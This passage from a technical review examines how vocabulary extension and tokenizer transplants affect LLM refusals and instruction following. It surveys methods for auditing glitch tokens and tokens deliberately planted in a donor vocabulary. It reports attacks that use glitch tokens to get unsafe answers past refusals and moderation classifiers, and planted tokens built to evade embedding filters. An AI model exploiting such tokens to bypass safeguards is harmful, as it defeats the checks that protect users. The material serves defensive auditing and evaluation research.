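| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 36 | 46 | 22 | 37 | 25 |
| ToxiGen | 9 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| ImplicitHate | 9 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 |
| IFEval | 73 | 30 | 34 | 47 | 38 |
| **Qwen3 14B** | | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 62 | 70 | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| ToxiGen | 11 | 11 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
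| ImplicitHate | 10 | 10 | 23 | 22 | 26 |
| IFEval | 65 | 61 | 55 | 60 | 30 |

Vocabulary extension mostly improved the models' scores on the three safety benchmarks. None of these benchmarks measures refusals, so a model could do well on all three and still explain how to make a weapon. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true answers to questions that many people get wrong. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate compare the probabilities that a model assigns to benign and hateful sentences.

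The gains also may not reflect safety at all. The original chat models, with their safety training intact, have the lowest or tied-lowest ToxiGen and ImplicitHate scores in the table. Merging in their weights, which restores chat behavior, lowers both scores. The new tokens made Qwen3 worse at several Bengali and Telugu tasks, while its ToxiGen scores in those languages at least doubled. New tokens change how many pieces a sentence is split into, and that alone may shift the probability the model assigns it. Llama's TruthfulQA average is also unreliable. After further training without new tokens, the model scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil and 94% in Sinhala, which looks more like a fixed pattern in choosing answers than a change in truthfulness.

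The IFEval results are more informative about post-training. Llama lost more than half of its score even though its middle layers never changed, so freezing those layers doesn't guarantee that behavior learned in post-training survives. ElChat recovered about a third of the loss, and it needed both repairs to do so. Copying the markers back without merging gave a score of 34, merging without copying gave 39, and doing both gave 47. Open-ended chat recovered less well. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares English answers with those of GPT-4, the original Llama won 34% of comparisons and the ElChat versions won about 2%.

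A year later, the same group tested refusals more directly. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained chat versions of OLMo 2, an older Ai2 model, on 200 million tokens of plain text in each of five languages. They do not describe adding tokens to the vocabulary. They measured safety with the English Tülu 3 suite, which mostly checks whether a model refuses harmful requests.

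| Version | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B | IFEval, 7B | IFEval, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 85.1 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| All weights trained | 79.7 | 73.7 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| Important columns frozen | 85.0 | 80.5 | 66.9 | 73.0 |

For the last version, they ran 500 of the model's original instruction examples through it and scored each weight's importance as its size times the typical size of its input. They then froze the half of the columns in each weight matrix with the highest total scores. They still trained both tables in full, so a model can keep its English refusals even when its tables are trained. Freezing randomly chosen columns kept the 7B model at 83.5, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from changing fewer weights.

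### Did the new tokens cause the loss?

A typical vocabulary extension adds new tokens, trains the model's weights further, and switches to text in a language the model handles less well. Any one of these changes could weaken refusals on its own.

The ElChat experiment has a partial control, in which models trained on the same text but kept their old vocabulary. The two smaller models' IFEval scores fell slightly more without new tokens than with them, so further training explains that drop. Qwen3 behaved differently. The table shows the percentage of English AlpacaEval comparisons it won.

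| Language of the training text | Original chat model | Further training only | New tokens and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 30.7 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 24.2 | 9.1 |
| Telugu | 30.7 | 27.1 | 6.7 |

Qwen3 officially supports Bengali and Telugu but not Amharic. In the two supported languages, further training alone did little harm, but adding new tokens did a lot. In Amharic, further training alone caused most of the loss. These results are the experiment's best evidence that new tokens can damage chat behavior by themselves, even in English, where they rarely appear in the prompt. The experiment covers only three languages and one model, and it measures the quality of answers, not refusals.

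The comparison is also flawed because each of the extended version's tokens covers more characters, so if both versions trained on 500 million tokens, the extended one trained on more text. In Amharic, it could be more than three times as much.

### Further training

Refusals are unusually easy to overwrite. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) traced this to how repetitive refusals are. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions accounted for about 1% of answers. Such refusals depend very little on the request. A Llama model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as fast as it learned an arbitrary unrelated sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a response is an "outlier" with little connection to the rest of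 what the model has learned, so later training can easily displace it.

In one experiment, training safety-tuned models on 10,000 harmless instructions made them more likely to comply with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.06% to 75.4% in a Mistral model and from 7.6% to 48.5% in Vicuna, an early chat model based on Llama. Safety training with more varied responses, tied to each request, helped only a little, and the Mistral model still reached 71.3%.

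Training on plain text in a new language will probably damage safety less than training on instruction data. Instruction data teaches a model to comply with whatever it is asked, which directly opposes refusal, while web pages contain hardly any requests. The OLMo 2 models' safety scores fell by 5 to 9 points, far less than the Mistral model's. But developers often fine-tune on instructions in the new language after extending the vocabulary, and that step could do more harm than the extension.

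A common precaution is to mix safety examples into the new data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that good examples are expensive to collect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that adding them doesn't reliably preserve refusals. A monitor may survive fine-tuning better than refusals do. According to earlier work cited in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a model can still represent a request as harmful after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

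### A new language

A chat model can also refuse harmful requests less often in some languages before any tokens are added. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. A developer who added Igala tokens to a model and then measured a 35% refusal rate might blame the new tokens for a gap that was already there.

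The size of the gap is uncertain. There were only 14 requests per language, so the standard error for Igala is about 13 percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed as stories, folklore or historical research. The scoring counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 20 words, so a long refusal written in Igala would count as compliance. Faruna reports a loss of 0.55 for Igala, which is the difference between the English and Igala refusal rates, but the paper's formula, 1 − R(Igala)/R(English), gives 0.61.

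A gap in refusal rates between languages is consistent with the finding that one refusal direction works across many languages. Adding the direction can induce refusal in any of them, even if a harmful request in a less familiar language activates it only weakly.

### Controls that would isolate the new tokens

There appears to be no published comparison of refusal rates in one chat model before and after vocabulary extension with a control for the other two causes. Six versions of the same chat model would provide it:

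| Version | New tokens | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | None |
| New rows only | Yes | None |
| New-language text, old vocabulary | No | New language |
| Full extension | Yes | New language |
| English text, old vocabulary | No | English |
| English text, added English tokens | Yes | English |

The difference between the third and fourth versions is the effect of the new tokens in a new language. The last two versions measure the same effect in a familiar language, using tokens for long English words that the old tokenizer splits. Comparing the two old-vocabulary runs shows how much the language of the training text matters. The version with untrained new rows shows whether averaged vectors alone can disturb a refusal.

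The extended-vocabulary and original-vocabulary runs should use the same training documents. The extended-vocabulary run will then take fewer steps, so a second original-vocabulary run, stopped at that number of steps, would show whether the difference in steps affects the results.

An extended model also keeps all its old tokens, so an experimenter can test it on the same harmful request encoded with the old tokenizer and with the new one. This check often isn't possible with a transplanted model. If the extended model refuses the old encoding but answers the new one, the new tokens in the prompt caused the failure. If it answers both, the damage is more likely to be in the trained weights.

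Every version of the model should get the same requests in English and in the new language. Native speakers should translate the requests and keep them equally blunt. Graders also have to be able to read the new language, because adapted models sometimes mix languages in their answers, and a search for English refusal phrases would misclassify those answers.

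## Checking the vocabulary for under-trained and planted tokens

In February 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) brought wide attention to glitch tokens, strings that OpenAI's models could not repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins had clustered the embeddings of GPT tokens and looked for the token nearest the center of each cluster. The same few odd tokens kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT wrote "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". An older GPT-3 model gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

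Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that the models had trouble with. About 241 were mild cases, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website" because the fragment rarely stands alone. The other 133 or so produced the really strange behavior. An audit that relies on repetition has to distinguish the two groups.

### Why some tokens get almost no training

Readers of the post traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upward one comment at a time. The most active members had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments that contained only a number. Their names were probably common in the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, so the names got their own tokens. If OpenAI then filtered such comments out of the model's training text, those tokens hardly ever appeared in it.

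Absence from the training text affects a token's two vectors differently. The input vector changes only when the token appears. If it never does, the vector keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the developer uses weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the share of the vector's length that remains after 100,000 steps is

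(1 − 0.0003 · 0.1)^100,000 ≈ 0.05.

The output vector w changes at every position in the training text, like that of the end-of-turn marker during training on web pages. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, each step is

w(new) = w − η · p · h,

where h is the model's final vector at that position, p is the probability it gave to the absent token, and η is the learning rate. The token's score falls until the model practically never writes it. In a model with a single table for input and output, these steps move the input vector too. One comment under the post explains the odd clusters in GPT-2 this way.

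### New glitch tokens after a vocabulary change

Under-trained tokens are most likely when the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found them in models that reuse another model's tokenizer, such as GPT-J and Phi-2. It also found new ones in Rakuten 7B, Qwen and Llama 3, whose developers extended existing vocabularies.

A tokenizer transplant can produce a bad token in two ways. If the donor model never learned the token, its donor vector is mostly noise, and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit approximates that noise with a weighted sum of shared tokens' vectors. If both models have the token but the base model never learned it, the transplant keeps the base model's poor vector. The new tokenizer may use that token more often than the old one did.

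Vocabulary extension can repeat the mismatch of 2023, because the developer builds the new tokenizer from one collection of text and may train the model on another, or on a filtered version of the first. In a run of 500 million tokens, like those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, a new token that appears once every 50 million tokens gets only ten training examples. The easiest precaution is to encode the training text with the new tokenizer before training, count how often each new token appears, and drop the rare ones.

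### Auditing the vocabulary

An audit can begin without running the model, by decoding each token to text and encoding that text again. If the tokenizer returns anything other than the original token, ordinary text never produces that token, and Land and Bartolo class it as unreachable. Unreachable tokens matter less as inputs, although the model could still output one. The auditor should repeat this test after any change to the merge rules, because a new rule can make an unreachable token reachable. Chat-turn markers and fragments of multi-byte characters need separate tests, since a prompt can't sensibly ask a model to repeat them.

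**Embedding vectors.** Land and Bartolo then look for vectors that show signs of little training, such as an unusually short input vector. In a model with a single embedding table, short vectors are a weaker clue, and the auditor can instead look for rows that resemble those of tokens known to be unused, such as padding slots. The ranking takes almost no compute, but it only identifies suspects, so the auditor prompts the model to check them. On Ai2's OLMo, prompting with the most suspicious 2% of tokens found 175 under-trained tokens, or 92% of the 191 found by prompting with the whole vocabulary.

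This check works less well on a vocabulary that has just been changed. A transplanted vector is a sum of well-trained vectors, so it can have a normal length without having been trained itself. The same is true of a new token that starts as the average of its pieces. Before a transplant, the auditor should inspect the donor's tables. After an extension, it helps to compare each new row with its starting value, because a row that has barely changed has probably had little training.

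In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 tokens in the vocabularies of seven models. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters. Glitch tokens tended to lie near one another in embedding space, so their tool, GlitchHunter, connects neighboring tokens in a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and repeats the process on the suspicious ones. This method can miss isolated glitch tokens.

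**Activations.** *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) detects glitch tokens from the model's internal activity as it processes each token. In Llama 2, glitch tokens produced unusual attention patterns and MLP activations, and the difference from normal tokens was largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. GlitchProber compresses these activations to a few dimensions and trains a small classifier on a labeled sample of glitch and normal tokens. The labels have to come from the model being audited, so a changed model needs a newly labeled sample.

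**Output uncertainty.** Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token and begin the answer for it, so that the very next token should be the one in question. They then measure the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 6.9. To avoid running the model on every token, GlitchMiner starts from one token c and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbors from the gradient:

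H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c).

The search tests the eight neighbors with the highest estimated entropy, then repeats from the one with the highest true entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three differently worded prompts. The search can miss tokens that the model confidently mistakes for others, because their entropy is low.

The most direct method is to test how a model behaves on every token in its vocabulary. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a framework for this called GlitchQuiz. When GlitchQuiz was later applied to ten models, each model had to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks.

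The table gives the cost and accuracy reported in each work. The 2024 figures come mostly from Llama 2-generation models and are now of historical interest.

| Method | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo, 2024 | One pass over the tables, then prompts for 2% of tokens | 92% recall on OLMo |
| GlitchHunter, 2024 | 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing every token | Precision up to 99.4%, average recall 63.2% |
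| GlitchProber, 2024 | About 40% less time than earlier tools, plus a labeled sample | Average F1 score 0.86 |
| GlitchMiner, 2026 | Gradients and prompts for a chosen number of candidates | 49% of its first 2,000 candidates were glitch tokens |
| GlitchQuiz, 2026 | Three prompts per token | Its own tests define a glitch token |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. If precision were perfect, a score of 0.86 would mean that GlitchProber found about 75% of the glitch tokens.

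Wu and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten chat models, allowing each method 2,000 candidates. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, the embedding check 886 and GlitchHunter 83. The embedding check therefore performs well for the compute it needs, and on Qwen2.5 7B it found slightly more than GlitchMiner (1,893 against 1,839). It did much worse on Llama 2 7B, where it found 186 and GlitchMiner 532. An auditor can't know in advance whether the embedding check will do well on a given model.

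Papers define glitch tokens differently, so their counts are not comparable. GlitchProber used one repetition prompt and classed 6,425 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens as glitches. By that standard, 2,000 tokens drawn at random would include about 400, close to what GlitchMiner found by searching under its stricter definition. GlitchQuiz is looser in another way, since a token can fail just because the model miscounts its letters. Many of the tokens it flags are probably not under-trained.

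For a single audit of a changed model, testing every token is practical. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens needs 450,000 short prompts, and the auditor can record each task separately and treat repeated failures of the repetition task as the most serious. The faster methods are more useful for checks during training. A ready-made scanner may not help, because the glitch test in garak, a tool that looks for weaknesses in language models, uses a fixed list of strings that matches the 2023 post. Passing that test is weak evidence about any other vocabulary.

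### Repairing a frozen model

Much the same group that built GlitchQuiz later developed a repair that does not change the model's weights. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. The model read it as a single glitch token and described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome" with a space, the model received normal tokens and answered correctly.

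Deleting the merge rule that creates a bad token keeps its text in pieces, but it can also remove good tokens, because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked well. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all glitch tokens, the share of tokens that failed their tests rose from 11.9% to 12.7% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 17.2% to 18.9% in Llama 3.1 8B.

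GlitchPatch keeps the tokenizer as it is and replaces the bad token afterwards. To prepare a replacement, it takes these steps:

1. List the ways to write the token's text using only normal tokens from the vocabulary, with at most eight extra tokens.
2. Rank these candidates by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighboring pieces, failed in a few quick tests.
3. Try the best eight in full prompts. Discard any that fail one of three basic tests, and score the rest on 12 others.
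4. Confirm the winner on four new tests. If it fails one, keep the original token.

The score in step 3 is

U = (failures fixed)/12 − 2 · (successes broken)/(original successes) − 0.02 · (tokens added)/8.

Suppose the model originally passed six of the 12 tests. A replacement that fixes five of the failed tests, breaks one that had passed and adds two tokens scores 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.079, which is above the required 0.05. If it broke two tests that had passed, its score would be negative and GlitchPatch would reject it.

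During use, GlitchPatch looks up each input token in the finished table and replaces any it finds there. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. Tang and colleagues also tried always splitting a token into the two pieces from its last merge, which fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models they tested. On questions about named entities, copying and code that contained glitch tokens, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. No normal token got worse when tested alone, because GlitchPatch never replaces one.

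GlitchPatch's table fits only one tokenizer and one set of weights, so the developer has to rebuild it after a transplant, an extension or any further training. Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight high-end GPUs. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no alternative spelling in normal tokens. GlitchPatch changes only the input, so it also can't stop a model from writing a bad token.

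Each GlitchPatch replacement retokenizes the text with a depth of up to eight, so it moves token boundaries and could itself weaken refusals. On four general benchmarks, 1.5% of questions triggered at least one replacement. Developers who install GlitchPatch should therefore rerun the refusal and monitor tests with it switched on. They should also set any probe threshold using activations on the patched sequence, since that is now the model's input.

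### Effects on refusals and monitors

Most reports about glitch tokens describe garbled output. The insults that Rumbelow and Watkins collected came from requests to repeat a string, so they don't show that a model will help with something harmful. Tang and colleagues write that users have reported glitches in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but those reports also describe strange text. GPT-3 answered some glitch tokens with "I can't do that", which a search for refusal phrases would count as a refusal.

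*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that simple attacks using glitch tokens produced unsafe answers 96.36% of the time on average. GlitchEdit, a repair that changes the glitch tokens' embeddings, reduced this to 2.87%. The attacks also transferred to commercial models and to moderation systems, which are separate classifiers that screen text. The 96.36% figure applies to deliberate attacks and doesn't show how often a glitch token that appears by chance leads to an unsafe answer.

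*GlitchPatch* comes closer to that case. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models (Mistral 7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.1 70B) and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. A judge model labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (%) | Unsafe answers (%) |
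|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 23.4 |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained module | 73.3 | 15.6 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 59.5 | 8.8 |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 86.7 | 6.1 |

The unrepaired model and GlitchPatch use identical text and weights, so the drop of 17 percentage points must come from the tokens. If the tokens that GlitchPatch couldn't fix kept their original effect, they would account for about half of the remaining unsafe answers.

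However, the experiment didn't include the same requests without glitch strings, so it doesn't show how often these models answer harmful requests anyway. A repair's success on spelling and repetition also doesn't reliably predict its effect on safety. GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left almost twice as many unsafe answers.

No published work appears to measure how glitch tokens affect an internal probe or the refusal direction. GlitchProber found that activations deviate most in later layers, so probes that read those layers may receive inputs unlike any in their training data and are worth testing. The safety measurements also all come from models with their original vocabularies. To take similar measurements on a model with a transplanted or extended vocabulary, an experimenter could insert newly found glitch tokens into harmful requests and compare three versions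 of each request: one with the canonical tokenization, one that splits the glitch token into normal pieces, and one that replaces it with an ordinary word.

### Planted donor tokens

Under-trained tokens arise by accident, but attackers can also plant tokens deliberately. The donor tokens of Liu and colleagues, for example, are harmless before a transplant and disruptive after it. An attacker can try to make the vectors of such tokens look normal, and Liu and colleagues found that filters for odd embeddings can miss them. A developer therefore needs to check where the vocabulary came from and how the finished model behaves.

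1. **Verify the files.** Compare the cryptographic hashes of the donor's tokenizer and weight files with those from its official release. A match rules out later tampering, but the release itself could contain a planted token.
2. **List the tokens found only in the donor.** Include reserved slots, because a vocabulary of the expected size can still contain an altered entry. With Llama 3 as the donor and Mistral NeMo as the base model, the list would have about 57,000 tokens, too many to read. The developer can sort it automatically by comparing it with earlier releases from the same family and counting how often each token occurs in a large body of ordinary text.
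3. **Quarantine the unexplained ones.** Leave out of the transplant any token whose origin nobody can explain. The tokenizer can usually write the same text with smaller tokens, so the cost is small. If the tokenizer needs the token to build longer ones, the developer can keep the merge rule but replace the token on the input side and block it on the output side.
4. **Test the model again after the transplant.** Run the same prompts through the model before and after, and look for tokens that it suddenly writes much more often.

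For the last check, Liu and colleagues measure the share of responses in which each token appears and rank the tokens by how much this share has risen. A harmless transplant also raises some shares, because the model may now write a word as one new token where it used several old ones. Counting how often the token's text appears, however the model splits it, removes most of these false alarms.

The auditor can also read the token's probability at each position without waiting for the model to write it. Suppose the probability reaches some limit q at no more than a fraction δ of positions. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of seeing the token in a response of T tokens is then at most

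1 − (1 − q)^T + δT.

With q = 0.000001, δ = 0.00001 and T = 500, the bound is about 0.55%. Confirming a δ this small takes at least 300,000 positions with no violation, or 600 responses of 500 tokens each. The guarantee holds only if the test prompts are at least as likely to reveal the problem as the prompts the model will get in use.

Liu and colleagues recommend adding almost empty prompts, where a healthy model should predict common words, and repeating the tests at several sampling temperatures. A rare token that stays among the most likely predictions across unrelated prompts is a strong warning sign. In that case the developer should discard the donor's files and start again from a trusted source or with a different transplant method. Fine-tuning is not a reliable substitute, because in their tests it suppressed the planted token mainly on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data.

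## Measuring what a model still understands when text is split differently

A model can misunderstand whole requests even when every token in its new vocabulary passes individual checks. If it gives no harmful answers after the vocabulary change, it may be refusing harmful requests, or it may no longer understand them. In the second case, the further training that often follows such a change could restore its understanding without restoring its refusals.

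A tester should therefore measure understanding first. One way is to pair each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as hotwiring a car with jump-starting a car, and split both the same way. If the model answers the harmless request sensibly, its response to the harmful one is informative.

### Scores on ordinary tasks

Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same test questions split into canonical tokens, randomly into finer tokens, and into single characters. To split a token randomly, their algorithm picks each piece with probability proportional to the number of ways to split the rest of the token. If the vocabulary contains "cat", "ca", "at" and the three letters, there are four ways to split "cat", and two of them begin with "c". The algorithm therefore picks "c" first half of the time, and "ca" or "cat" a quarter of the time each, which makes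 all four splits equally likely.

The table gives scores in percent. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four options each. The last column shows the share of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Split | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8K | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Canonical | 94.4 | 71.7 | 87.3 | 100 |
| | Random | 92.2 | 68.0 | 81.2 | 93.4 |
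| | Characters | 90.8 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Canonical | 91.3 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 100 |
| | Random | 78.7 | 56.6 | 70.3 | 87.7 |
| | Characters | 69.8 | 44.2 | 66.0 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Canonical | 85.4 | 59.5 | 73.9 | 100 |
| | Random | 48.4 | 43.2 | 50.8 | 73.1 |
| | Characters | 36.4 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 62.0 |

The shares in the last column flatter the weaker models, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. With single characters, OLMo 2 kept 43% of its ARC-Easy score. But guessing gives 25%, and of its margin above guessing the model kept only

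(36.4 − 25) / (85.4 − 25) ≈ 19%.

Qwen2.5 kept 95% by the same measure. Testers comparing a model before and after a vocabulary change should subtract the guessing rate in this way.

Scores generally fell as the splits became finer, but the effect of individual splits varied widely. Wolf and colleagues tested 526 extra splits, one at a time, across 20 sentences and measured how each changed the probability that the pretrained OLMo 2 7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median split multiplied the probability by about 0.90, 39% of splits raised it, and the worst divided it by about 56.

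They also split 16 of the sentences further, up to a depth of 20. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation in the results, and the choice of splits within a sentence accounted for 21%. The remaining 36% came from a rise with depth common to all sentences. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add more prompts before adding random splits of each prompt.

### Splits that raise scores

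Llama 3.1 8B did better on some tasks when Zheng and colleagues changed the split.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The first three tasks used single characters, which may give the model more direct access to spelling. The arithmetic task regrouped digits instead. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 | 207 | 991 | 3. Grouping from the right gives 8 | 492 | 079 | 913, which lines up the thousands and millions of different numbers. Although both versions have four tokens, grouping from the right almost doubled accuracy at a depth of zero.

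In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) found that OLMo 2 7B solved some programming problems only when the prompt was retokenized, although it did worse on retokenized prompts on average. A new tokenizer could also improve some abilities while damaging others, so a higher score on one task is weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

### Why instruction tuning matters

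Models that have only been pretrained perform much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 questions split into single characters, at most 32% of the words in their answers were common English words. The answers could still be on topic. For example, one model replied to a user who liked to host guests by writing about "haviin gauests at your hoome".

Zheng and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model's ability to read retokenized text from the way it writes a response. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 90.8% of retokenized words correctly, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). But both versions seem to confuse retokenized words with misspelled ones. A pretrained model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent misspellings. Instruction tuning teaches it to write a clean reply even when the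 user's message looks misspelled.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B in five ways and tested each version on text split into single characters to find out which part of instruction tuning matters.

| Training data and loss | Replies |
|---|---|
| Chat template, loss on the reply only | Fluent |
| Chat template, loss on the instruction as well | Fluent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels in place of the chat template | Fluent |
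| Instruction and reply joined without any labels | Incoherent |
| Chat template around two halves of one passage | Incoherent |

Common English words made up 79% of the words in the replies with standard training, 7% without labels, and 18% with the divided passage. The model apparently needs both examples of one speaker answering another and a marker where the speaker changes. A tokenizer transplant that damages the chat-turn markers could therefore make replies less fluent as well as weaken refusals.

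Jain and colleagues offer evidence that the ability to read retokenized text develops earlier. They showed OLMo 2 7B a passage twice, first retokenized and then in canonical form, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Seeing the retokenized copy first raised the typical probability of the correct next token from about 8% to about 94%. This ability grew during pretraining.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, OLMo 2's failure rate on retokenized prompts fell early in pretraining and again at the start of instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that models' robustness to retokenization comes mainly from post-training. But the failure rate on canonical prompts fell at the same two points, so the second drop may partly reflect a general improvement in programming.

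### How layers rebuild words

Even canonical tokens can be fragments that don't match the meaningful parts of a word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into n | ort | he | astern. None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to learn to recover the word from the sequence.

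In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they found the vector in the embedding table closest to the residual stream at the last piece. That vector belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time at layer 15, and for 93% of the words it did so after at least one layer.

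In the first few layers, attention brings information from a word's earlier pieces to its last one. MLP layers then add a vector that resembles the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that carried the word, in about 5% of layers, the recovery rate for words with common suffixes fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

Llama 2 named the right capital for 88% of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. Its accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the outputs carrying the country's name, and to 74% when they removed other outputs at random.

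Yang, Yang and colleagues found a similar process in text split into single characters (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, 2026). They measured the share of a question's canonical tokens that they could read from the activations at each layer. The table gives the highest share in any layer and the loss in accuracy on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Tokens recovered (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
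|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9 | 35.8 |

The highest share of tokens a model recovers is a poor guide to performance across model families. Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy. How early the model recovers them seems to matter more. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues erased the recovered words from the early layers onward, accuracy dropped sharply in all three models, but erasing them only in later layers made little difference. Blocking attention between the letters of a word in the first five layers reduced recovery.

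Where a word is split can determine whether a model still processes it as that word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that Llama 2 7B processes ad | vanced almost like the whole word. But after advance | d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". They also compared two vectors from near the end of the network, one at the last piece of the split word and one for the unsplit word. For the fifth of splits with the most similar vectors, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time, against 24% for the least similar fifth.

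Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, but they dispute that the MLP looks up a stored word. When they gradually scaled the MLP's output, the similarity changed smoothly, with no sudden switch. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's internal lexicon as "soft", combining several vectors. In both accounts, the process happens mainly in the early and middle layers.

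Busigin and Pinter's comparison could also help find words that a model rebuilds badly after a tokenizer transplant. These would be the words whose vectors have low similarity to the original model's vectors for the same words. The comparison works best before any further training, which can move the vectors for other reasons.

### Using rebuilt words as new tokens

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the opposite change, from several short tokens to one long token, by adding words that the tokenizer splits to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary. For each added word, they took the model's internal vector from the earliest layer at which the model could read that vector as the whole word. They used a linear map to turn the vector into rows for the embedding and output tables. They then trained two small correction matrices on 20 million tokens and kept the rest of the model frozen.

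The table gives the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly across all words. The last column uses the average of each word's pieces, the common choice for new tokens, with the same correction step.

| Text | Original vocabulary | Rebuilt vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

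The model's layers can therefore handle long tokens they never received in training, if the new vectors are good. Averaging was especially harmful in Arabic. The method can't add every word, since about 23% of the multi-token words in an earlier test could not be read from any layer. The experiment used a pretrained model, so there were no refusals to preserve.

### Differences between languages

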